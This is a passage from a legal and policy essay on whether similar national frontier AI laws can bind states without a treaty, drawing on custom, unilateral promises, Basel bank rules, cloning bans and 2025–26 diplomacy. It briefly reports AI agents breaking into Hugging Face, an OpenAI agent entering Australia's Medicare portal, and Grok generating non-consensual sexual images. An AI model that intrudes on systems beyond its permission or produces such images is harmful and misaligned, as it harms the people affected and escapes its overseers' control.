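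Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is the trust dilemma, with companies in place of governments. Restraint makes sense for Anthropic only if it expects OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers to show restraint too, and none of the frontier laws gives it that assurance. The argument may be sound, but it also shows how little others can rely on one company's promise when keeping it would put that company behind its competitors.

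SB 53, which had taken effect less than two months earlier, did not prevent the change because Anthropic had made the promise in its voluntary policy, not in the framework it wrote to satisfy the law.

California's rules on changing the framework that developers must publish are fairly light too. In the earlier example, Cedar had to add safeguards because its model tripled beginners' success with a dangerous virus, exceeding Cedar's limit of a doubling. Suppose Cedar gets that result on 1 June. On 2 June it raises the limit to a fivefold increase and releases the model without the safeguards. Under California's 30-day rule, it can wait until 2 July to publish the new limit and explain the change.

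Cedar would still take some risks. It must publish a transparency report on the day of release, including a summary of its risk assessments, and readers could compare those results with the limit still on its website. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old framework online was misleading. A company that expects to have to defend a change in public may also decide not to make it. But SB 53 does not require a waiting period before a new limit applies, and no official has to approve the new limit.

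The EU's rules would give Cedar less freedom. If Cedar had signed the Code, the Commission would receive the revised framework within five business days and could intervene well before California's 30 days ended.

The FRONTIER Act copies California's 30-day rule, but it would still make a change like Cedar's harder because federal regulations would set minimum requirements for every framework. If Cedar had also spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, a licensed organisation would judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and Cedar could not change that organisation's standard by raising its own limit.

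### Is it useful that the rules are easy to change?

A defender of the present laws could answer that the rules need to change quickly because AI does. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but the state's legislature can widen it in the next session. Illinois added an audit requirement less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. The parties to a treaty might need years to agree on similar amendments, and some might never ratify them.

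There is a good argument for making technical details, such as the computation threshold or the list of tests, easy to revise. It is less persuasive for the basic commitment to restrain a dangerous model. A government or company is most tempted to abandon that commitment when keeping it hurts its interests, which is also when other countries most need to rely on it. Easy revision has so far allowed Illinois to strengthen the common rules, but it has also allowed Colorado to weaken its AI Act and Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause.

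A defender of converging national rules could argue that four jurisdictions' laws are harder to reverse than one's. Suppose each jurisdiction independently has a 20% chance of repealing its law within five years. The chance that all four laws are repealed is then 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If companies keep one worldwide policy to satisfy whichever strict jurisdiction remains, the rules could survive several repeals.

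But the four decisions are connected. Add a 20% chance that Congress displaces all three state laws without an adequate replacement, and the chance of losing all four becomes:

0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2^3) ≈ 4%

This is about 26 times higher, although still low. The chance that only the EU's law survives is about 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show why counting laws overstates their security. The federal government can pressure the states through lawsuits and grants, and the EU through tariffs, so a single administration could weaken all four laws.

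A treaty could be more secure than converging national rules and still be adaptable. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments that fail to reach consensus can vote by qualified majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every party without further ratification. An AI treaty could let governments adjust computation thresholds in the same way, and require notice before any government abandoned the underlying commitment.

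## Can similar national laws come to bind states to one another?

A domestic law gives other countries no right to have it kept in force. If California repealed SB 53, Japan would have no legal grounds to complain, even if ten more legislatures had copied the statute.

Domestic laws can still contribute to international law. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, requires the court to apply custom and general principles of law as well as treaties. The ICJ has also held that a government can bind itself with a public promise. So the frontier AI laws could in theory lead to obligations between states without a treaty.

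### Custom

Customary international law is unwritten law that arises from what states do. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by a UN body of legal experts, give two conditions for such a rule. States must generally follow a practice, and they must do so because they believe international law requires or allows it. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) brought these conclusions to all governments' attention.

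Legislation counts as state practice. Where member states have fully transferred a power to the EU, the EU's conduct can count as theirs, so the AI Act might represent the practice of 27 countries. The laws of California and New York count for less. Their conduct is formally conduct of the United States, but a central government's practice usually carries more weight, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

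According to the International Law Commission, the behaviour of companies does not count as practice, although governments' reactions to it can. This seriously weakens the claim that the laws have created a de facto global threshold. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic applied one safety framework in every country for twenty years, their conduct alone would not create a customary rule.

The practice must also include the states most involved in the activity, which for frontier AI are surely the United States and China. It must also be nearly uniform. In the Fisheries case of 1951, the ICJ rejected a supposed ten-mile rule for measuring bays because some states used ten miles and others used different limits. By the same reasoning, Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 do not establish a customary threshold. A vaguer rule, that governments must make frontier developers assess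 severe risks, would have a better chance of becoming custom.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a government that complies with its own domestic law does not thereby show that it believes international law requires the practice. It would show this if, for example, it told its parliament that international law required a bill. Supporters of the frontier laws gave other reasons. Governor Newsom cited the lack of a federal framework, and New York's legislators cited gaps in what developers published. After an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive. That complaint is not evidence of a rule between states, because it was addressed to a company. A formal protest that the United States had a legal duty to make OpenAI report would have been evidence of one.

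Customary international law has grown out of domestic statutes before. A US law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects, and most other countries later passed similar laws. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice found that the practice had become so widely accepted that general international law may now require an assessment when an industrial project could seriously harm a neighbouring country.

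Environmental impact assessment is the most encouraging precedent for the frontier laws, which also spread a duty to assess risks. But it took forty years to move from national law to international custom, and governments supported the change with a treaty in 1991 and a declaration at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The ICJ also left each country to decide what its assessments should contain. If frontier risk assessment became custom in the same way, governments would have to require some kind of assessment, but they would have no common limit on what a model may do.

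A new customary rule could also fail to bind the countries that matter most. A state is exempt if it objects clearly, publicly and persistently while the rule is forming, and the United States or China could do so.

### Principles that legal systems share

The ICJ can also apply principles found in legal systems around the world, such as the principle that a final judgment settles a dispute. Under the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a lawyer must show that a principle is common to the world's legal systems by comparing a wide range of systems from different regions. The principle must also be compatible with international law. The Commission's members adopted this test on 27 April 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

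The frontier AI laws clearly do not meet the standard for binding states to one another. Three of the four come from a single country, and Schwab and colleagues found very few binding duties to evaluate models even among the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

Broader rules would more easily qualify as general principles of law. Most legal systems make people pay for damage they wrongly cause, and many require extra care from anyone who handles dangerous things. However, a judge could not derive a computation threshold or a 15-day reporting deadline from such a principle. Courts also turn to general principles mainly when treaties and custom leave a question unanswered, so these principles are better suited to filling gaps than to starting a new system of regulation.

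### Duties that states already have

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law already applies to AI, and that a new treaty is therefore "not a given". It warns that treaties take a long time and that governments might weaken existing protections to reach agreement. It mentions existing standards such as due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to others.

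The ICJ applied a duty of this kind in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

Frontier AI laws could make such a duty more demanding by showing what a careful government does. If the EU, South Korea and several US states all require developers to manage severe risks, a government that requires nothing will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

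The laws also give officials information. Suppose Cedar, the large developer in the earlier examples, tells California that thieves are using its model to attack hospitals in Canada. The United States could not easily claim ignorance after that, because international law treats California's agencies as part of the American state. It might then have a duty to warn Canada, although SB 53 does not require a warning. This argument is untested, and a court could decide that a report to a state emergency office does not count as notice to the federal government.

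Governments also disagree about how far due diligence applies to computer networks. In 2015, a UN expert group described it as a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission debated its first report on due diligence in June and July 2026, so an authoritative statement of the duty is probably years away.

Human rights law may provide another basis. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, argues in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must reduce massive risks to life even when the probability is low or unclear. A government could cite its frontier law as evidence that it had done so. But Vöneky does not think existing duties are enough. She points out that high-risk AI, unlike other high-risk technologies, has no international treaty of its own, and she wants governments to negotiate one.

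### A public promise can bind a government

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ in 1973 to stop it from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 tests would be France's last in the atmosphere. The ICJ decided in December 1974 that these statements bound France. It therefore found, by nine votes to six, that the claims no longer had any object.

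France's promise was binding because people with authority to speak for France made it publicly and showed that they intended France to be bound. France received nothing in return, and the promise did not need any other government's acceptance to be binding.

The ICJ interprets such promises narrowly. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand returned to the court and lost, because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests. In a 1986 judgment on a border dispute, the court also refused to treat a remark Mali's president had made to the press as a binding promise.

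A legislature addresses a frontier AI statute to people and companies, not to other governments, so the statute is not a promise of this kind. But a government could add a promise about how it will use the statute, as the United States did in a trade dispute with the EU in 1999. The EU had complained that a US law allowed American officials to punish trading partners before the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled. A WTO panel found the law's wording troubling, but accepted it because the US government had promised to apply it only in line with WTO rules. The panel added that its finding would no longer stand if the United States abandoned that promise.

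A US president could make a similar promise about AI, for instance that until 2030 the United States will not let any company release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without an independent test. Other governments could then complain if the United States broke the promise. In the trust dilemma described earlier, this might raise a rival's confidence more than a statute would. But the promise would be less secure than a treaty, since it would contain no inspections and the president would write its terms alone. Under guidelines the International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a government may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, which leaves some room to revoke it for good reasons.

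No government appears to have made such a declaration about its frontier AI rules. California's governor could not make one, because he has no authority to bind the United States.

### What California and New York may agree with foreign governments

The US Constitution gives foreign policy mainly to the federal government. Article I, section 10, prohibits US states from making treaties. It also requires them to get Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, although courts have allowed many modest agreements without it.

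Even a US state's domestic law can be invalid if it interferes with foreign policy. In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law restricting its purchases from companies that did business with Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it undermined the flexible sanctions that Congress had authorised the president to manage.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. California wanted to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid insurance. The president had agreed with Germany and other governments to settle such claims through a voluntary process, and the court held that the state law conflicted with that policy, even though the agreements did not expressly override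 state law.

SB 53 looks safe under both rulings for now, because it regulates companies without singling out any foreign country. That could change if a president made an international agreement on AI, which could weaken a state law as well as support it. If the United States and China agreed that developers would report incidents only to national authorities, in confidence, a developer could rely on *Garamendi* to argue that California's reporting rules interfered with the agreement.

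The closest guide to what California can agree with foreign governments is the 2014 link between its carbon market and Quebec's. Companies in each place can use emission permits issued by the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, claiming that the link was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered with foreign policy. A federal district judge rejected all these claims in 2020, and no higher court ruled on them.

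To decide whether the agreement needed Congress's consent, the judge considered whether it created a joint regulatory body or prevented either side from changing its own rules. It did neither. An agreement with the European Commission that set up a joint AI regulator, or barred California from amending SB 53 alone, would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The features that would make such an agreement most like a treaty are therefore also the most likely to make it unlawful without Congress's consent.

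The carbon market also shows how fragile a loose agreement can be. Ontario joined on 1 January 2018, and a newly elected government cancelled its programme that summer, although under the agreement a departing member was supposed to try to give twelve months' notice. California and Quebec had to block trades with Ontario's accounts at once.

### What a non-binding memorandum can do

Governments and regulators often cooperate through a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what they intend to do without creating a legal duty. On 1 April 2024, the United States and the United Kingdom signed one on testing advanced AI. Their AI safety institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two governments needed no treaty for this, but neither would have had a legal remedy if the other had stopped.

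State regulators can sign such documents too. In June 2024, California's privacy agency signed a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart that included joint research on new technologies. New York's AI office could use a similar document to connect its frontier law with Europe's, telling the European Commission that it intends to pass on incident reports that concern Europe. The office is already allowed to send incident reports to "other governmental entities", but New York would first have to decide whether that phrase includes foreign governments.

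Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how regulators manage without binding arrangements between states. From December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour, including images of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, the UK opened an investigation, the European Commission ordered xAI to preserve documents, and California's attorney general told the company to stop. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Governments broadly agreed that the conduct was wrong, but each could act only within its own borders.

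The article proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange information within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. It also proposes that governments make agreements that would legally oblige them to respond to one another's warnings. It presents these as a quick alternative because they need no new treaty body. But a written agreement that legally obliges states is a treaty, even if it has another name and creates no new body. Such treaties can also be quick. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it entered into force in October.

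Calling a document a memorandum does not settle its legal status either. In 1994 the ICJ held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. In June 2026 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements, including one on how to tell them from binding ones. According to the legal research centre ICLRC, governments find the work useful, but some worry that it could bring legal rules into arrangements they had deliberately kept outside the law.

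### Banking rules without a treaty

Bank regulation is the most successful example of similar national rules standing in for a treaty. Central banks and regulators from rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and caused losses abroad. The committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. Its decisions have no legal force, so they take effect only when members put them into domestic law.

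In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a joint rule for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Other countries, especially Japan, had reason to fear that the rule would apply to their banks in New York and London. In 1988 the whole Basel Committee agreed on the first common standard, a minimum of 8% of assets, weighted by risk, which more than 100 countries eventually adopted. If the EU and the United States converged on AI rules, those rules could conceivably spread in a similar way.

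The committee has reviewed its members' rules since 2012 and publishes a grade for each. It judged China's capital rules "compliant" in 2013. In 2014 it gave the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Members often correct their rules during a review to avoid a bad grade. But the EU kept an exemption for certain derivatives despite the reviewers' criticism, and the committee could not force the EU to remove it.

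The highest-quality capital of large international banks grew from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because the financial crisis had made investors and governments more cautious.

The earlier standards had failed to prevent that crisis. From 2004, the committee allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. The British bank Northern Rock received permission to do so in June 2007 and needed emergency support from the Bank of England that September. In a later exercise, the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

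When banks may use their own models to estimate risk, a low estimate reduces the capital they must hold. Frontier AI laws have the same weakness when they let developers choose their own tests and risk thresholds. In 2017 the Basel Committee set a limit for banks, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets may not be counted as less than 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Suppose the standard method gives $60 billion and a bank's model gives $30 billion. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it would need $4.8 billion under the standard method and $2.4 billion under its own model. With the limit, it must use $43.5 billion and hold about $3.5 billion.

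The floor also shows how much the system depends on large members. US regulators proposed rules to carry out the 2017 reforms in July 2023, but had not finished them by the end of 2025. The UK postponed its version to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. British regulators did not want their banks to bear a cost that American competitors avoided. Because the standard was not a treaty, the UK could not claim that the American delay broke an obligation.

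### Cloning and heritable genome editing

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government opposed the practice. The talks failed because the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which countries such as the UK and Belgium wanted to allow. In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

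Many countries banned human cloning through their own laws rather than through a global treaty. California banned it in 1997, and the Council of Europe adopted a binding protocol against it for its region in 1998. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Domestic laws may be part of the reason, but cloning is also unreliable and dangerous, and few people have much to gain from it.

Rules on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA that a child passes on to later generations, developed in a similar way. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it.

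In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but carried no criminal penalty of their own. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. Similar rules in dozens of countries had not prevented the births, because China's rule was weak.

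This case also shows how hard it is to turn similar laws into customary international law. Far more countries prohibit heritable genome editing than regulate frontier AI, but lawyers would still have to show that governments believe international law requires the ban. The UN General Assembly has recognised that a resolution can be evidence of a customary rule but cannot create one by itself. The UN's declaration on cloning is weak evidence because 34 governments voted against it, although many of them objected to the wider ban and did not want to allow reproductive cloning.

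### What the frontier laws have in common with each case

| | Bank capital | Cloning and heritable editing | Frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint standard-setter | Yes, including the United States and China | No worldwide body with that role | None |
| Common limit | Minimum capital ratios | Similar bans in many countries | Computation thresholds that differ; developers choose their risk thresholds |
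| Peer review of national rules | Yes, with published grades | No | No |
| Advantage from breaking ranks | Moderate | Usually small | Possibly very large |

Like the banking rules, the frontier laws apply to a small number of large companies that operate across borders, and in both cases a failure in one country can hurt people in others. But the governments that wrote the frontier laws have no joint body in which to agree on changes. CSIS found that the laws became similar partly because the same experts and companies worked on them. Those experts and companies cannot commit a government to keeping its law in line with the others.

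The frontier laws developed more like the bans on cloning, since each legislature acted without a common standard-setter. The cloning bans nevertheless share a clear rule that a doctor may not implant a cloned embryo, whatever precautions the clinic takes. They also face little commercial pressure, which is probably the main reason they worked without coordination. That condition is missing for frontier AI, because a company that released a powerful model early could earn billions, and a government might gain a military advantage.

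A joint standard-setter for AI could build on existing institutions. Just Security suggests using the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to warn members about incidents, provided that China's network takes part. But in July 2025 China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. If this led to two rival bodies, each without one of the two leading countries, they would be much less useful than the Basel Committee.

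California and New York could probably take part in such a body even though they cannot make treaties. State insurance regulators already belong to the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which writes non-binding standards for the industry. But the two states could not speak for the federal government or accept limits on its military projects.

Peer review might be easier to introduce. Reviewers from several countries could check whether each law covers the most dangerous models and whether officials enforce it, then publish a grade. They could also repeat the Basel exercise with AI by asking Cedar and its rival Dogwood to assess the same model. Regulators could use the results to see how far apart the companies' thresholds were, then set a common minimum, as the Basel Committee did. Each legislature would still be free to reject that minimum.

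## Do domestic laws give governments a reason to avoid international prohibitions?

A government that does not want an international prohibition on some use of AI can answer calls for one by saying it already has a law. Suppose a journalist asks a European minister why her government will not support a worldwide ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. Without a domestic law, she would have to defend the refusal on its merits. Instead, she can truthfully say that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to assess and reduce that risk. Many listeners would not notice that the Act requires developers to manage the risk, whereas the ban would stop them from releasing the models.

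One objection to frontier AI laws is that they make it politically easier for governments to refuse an international prohibition. This could be true even if the laws also make AI safer.

### Excuses and lost urgency

A domestic law could help a government avoid an international prohibition, whether or not anyone intends it to. Officials who have already decided to refuse a prohibition may cite the law as an excuse to deflect criticism. The law may also reduce the urgency without anyone using it as an excuse, if voters and legislators feel that someone is dealing with the problem and stop pressing for an agreement.

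A government that uses its AI law as an excuse for refusing an international prohibition has to do so publicly, so the excuse will appear in speeches and parliamentary answers. If the law instead makes a prohibition seem less urgent, there may be no record of it, because ministers rarely announce what they have stopped worrying about. If governments never cited their AI laws when refusing prohibitions, that would therefore be good evidence that they weren't deliberately using the laws as excuses, but weak evidence that the laws hadn't reduced their sense of urgency.

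Experiments on climate policy suggest that frontier AI laws might reduce support for a treaty. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a cheap measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect weakened when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve, so the risk to a treaty may be greater if politicians exaggerate what AI laws do.

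But a domestic law can also make a prohibition easier to accept, because companies have already done some of the work needed to comply. Suppose a government accepts a prohibition whenever refusing would harm it more than accepting. The scores below are invented.

| | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic law | 8 | 6 | Accept |
| Domestic law, and a prohibition close to what companies already do | 4 | 3 | Accept |
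| Domestic law, and a prohibition that demands much more | 4 | 6 | Refuse |

In this example, the law halves the criticism a government would face for refusing the prohibition. It changes the government's decision only when the prohibition requires something the law does not, such as stopping a training run. Domestic laws are therefore most likely to obstruct the demanding prohibitions that would make the largest difference.

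Few people seem to argue in print that domestic laws give governments a reason to avoid international prohibitions, and several prominent campaigners for prohibitions make other arguments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN in September 2025, treats the AI Act's prohibited practices as a foundation for an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked "where is the action?" on AI governance. Türk directed his criticism at the "handful of men" who control the leading companies.

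Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, comes close to making the opposite charge, that leaders can use the promise of a treaty to avoid enforcing existing laws. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking. The European Commission's record partly supports this view. Its president signed an international appeal for control of frontier models in September 2026, and two months later the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had.

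### What governments agreed to in 2025 and 2026

The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, though it does not endorse a particular list. Its organisers suggested that by the deadline the UN General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing governments could start them.

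That same week, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

He repeated the point at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. A day later, the United States nevertheless joined 85 other countries in signing the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary measures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The AI researcher Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged governments to build on them to develop binding commitments.

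Most of the year's diplomacy took place in September, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations. On 21 September, representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), organised by Finland and Norway. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

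The text contains no prohibition and starts no negotiations, although some press reports describe it as a call for binding oversight. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN.

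*Statement*, a Future of Life Institute commentary (Aguirre, 2026), reports that the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But he was willing to deal directly with China. American and Chinese officials had already promised further talks on AI safety on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits the two countries to prohibit anything.

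On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "all options", including a UN framework convention. Such a treaty would set general principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Governments could presumably add prohibitions later. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

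Three days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation.

Governments came closest to negotiating a prohibition in November, in talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Delegates agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention under which they met requires consensus, so any one country could block it. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States.

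The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop an AI risk management framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the result a political appeal rather than an agreement, and reports no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. None of these meetings produced the red lines that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year.

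### The reasons governments give

American officials don't seem to use frontier laws as an excuse to avoid international prohibitions. They could have told the UN that most leading developers already had to comply with California's SB 53, but in their main statements they gave other reasons.

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, objected that international bodies would bring bureaucracy, hold back innovation and sacrifice "national self-determination". On domestic rules, he said the administration wanted to help legislators write a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and to prevent censorship. But Congress had not passed that framework, and he did not list catastrophic risk among its subjects.

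The timing is also evidence against the charge. Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, five days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Trump's rejection at the UN came a year later, a week before the White House accord. Neither the state law nor the accord can have been the original reason for the government's position, although officials might still cite them in future.

The accord would make a better excuse than state AI laws, because it is the president's own policy and the administration has tried to override those laws. An American diplomat could say that the leading companies have already accepted controls and auditors. That would be misleading unless the diplomat added that the accord is voluntary.

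European officials have cited existing laws in a dispute over a prohibition, but it was an EU ban, not an international one. When four members of the European Parliament asked about AI models that generate sexual deepfakes, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that existing laws, starting with the EU's Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. EU legislators banned such systems anyway in the Omnibus of July 2026. The case shows that a regulator may resist a prohibition by pointing to the laws it already enforces, and that legislators can overrule it.

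The British government made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. In April 2015 the Foreign Office told *The Guardian* that it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already regulated such weapons sufficiently, though here the government was citing international law rather than a British statute.

Disability rights offer a clearer example of a domestic law used against a treaty. The United States signed the UN's disability convention in 2009, but in December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for ratification, five votes short of the required two-thirds. Some opponents said the treaty was unnecessary because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 already protected disabled people. Supporters cited the same act to argue that the treaty followed the American model and would require little of the country. Opponents also feared that a UN committee would interfere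 in American families, so the vote does not show how much the domestic law mattered.

### Governments with and without frontier laws

If domestic laws made it easier to refuse international prohibitions, governments that have such laws should be less willing to support international rules. The table compares eight governments. "The leaders' call" is the appeal of 21 September, and the last column gives each government's position when the appeal was published.

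| Government | Frontier AI law | Position on international rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | The Commission's president signed the leaders' call |
| South Korea | Yes | Did not sign |
| China | No; its binding rules mostly concern content | Did not sign, but proposed a world AI organisation in 2025 |
| United States | Only in three states | Did not sign; rejects global governance of AI |
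| United Kingdom | No | Did not sign |
| Australia | Planned for 2027 | Signed |
| Canada | No | Signed |
| Singapore | No | Signed; also raised the idea of a UN convention |

Governments with domestic AI laws do not seem more reluctant to sign than the others. Eight of the 27 countries in which the AI Act applies signed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 166 UN members (7%). These figures do not support the claim that the Act has made governments less keen on international rules. They do not show that it made them keener either, because Finland and Norway probably approached their neighbours first.

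Not signing does not necessarily mean refusal either. France did not sign, but President Emmanuel Macron promotes his own Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that signing the leaders' call is easy for a government, because the call doesn't prohibit anything. The charge is that domestic laws give governments a reason to avoid strict international prohibitions, and no government has yet had to vote on one for frontier models. A minister could sign the call in September and still cite the AI Act a year later as a reason to reject a proposed ban.

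### Other reasons for refusing

Rivalry explains much of the American position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the administration's plan for AI includes countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It adds that officials doubt AI poses risks large enough to justify global rules, and that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Rivalry and these doubts are enough to explain the government's refusal without SB 53.

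The administration has not rejected all cooperation. In June 2026 a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). This and the talks with China suggest that Washington objects most to international bodies with authority over AI and is more willing to make arrangements with particular governments.

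The Trump administration also opposes the state laws that could serve as an excuse for avoiding a treaty. Kratsios said in Delhi that AI governance "must be local", two months after Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He evidently meant national governance, not state governance. The state legislators who passed the frontier laws have no vote at the UN, so the decision to refuse a treaty rests with federal officials, who mostly oppose those laws. The charge that governments use domestic laws to avoid a treaty therefore fits the United States poorly, at least until Congress passes a federal law that diplomats can present as their own.

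China is also a difficult case for the charge, since it has many AI regulations and still wants an international organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, argues for such a body because national rules leave gaps and attract developers to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. But CSIS thinks the Chinese government sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. Proposing an organisation is also much easier than accepting a prohibition when inspectors could check compliance in Chinese laboratories.

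Many developing countries have had a different worry. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some governments suspected that safety rules were a way to deny them AI. They feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Governments with this fear might reject a prohibition whether or not they had their own AI law. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing AI risks.

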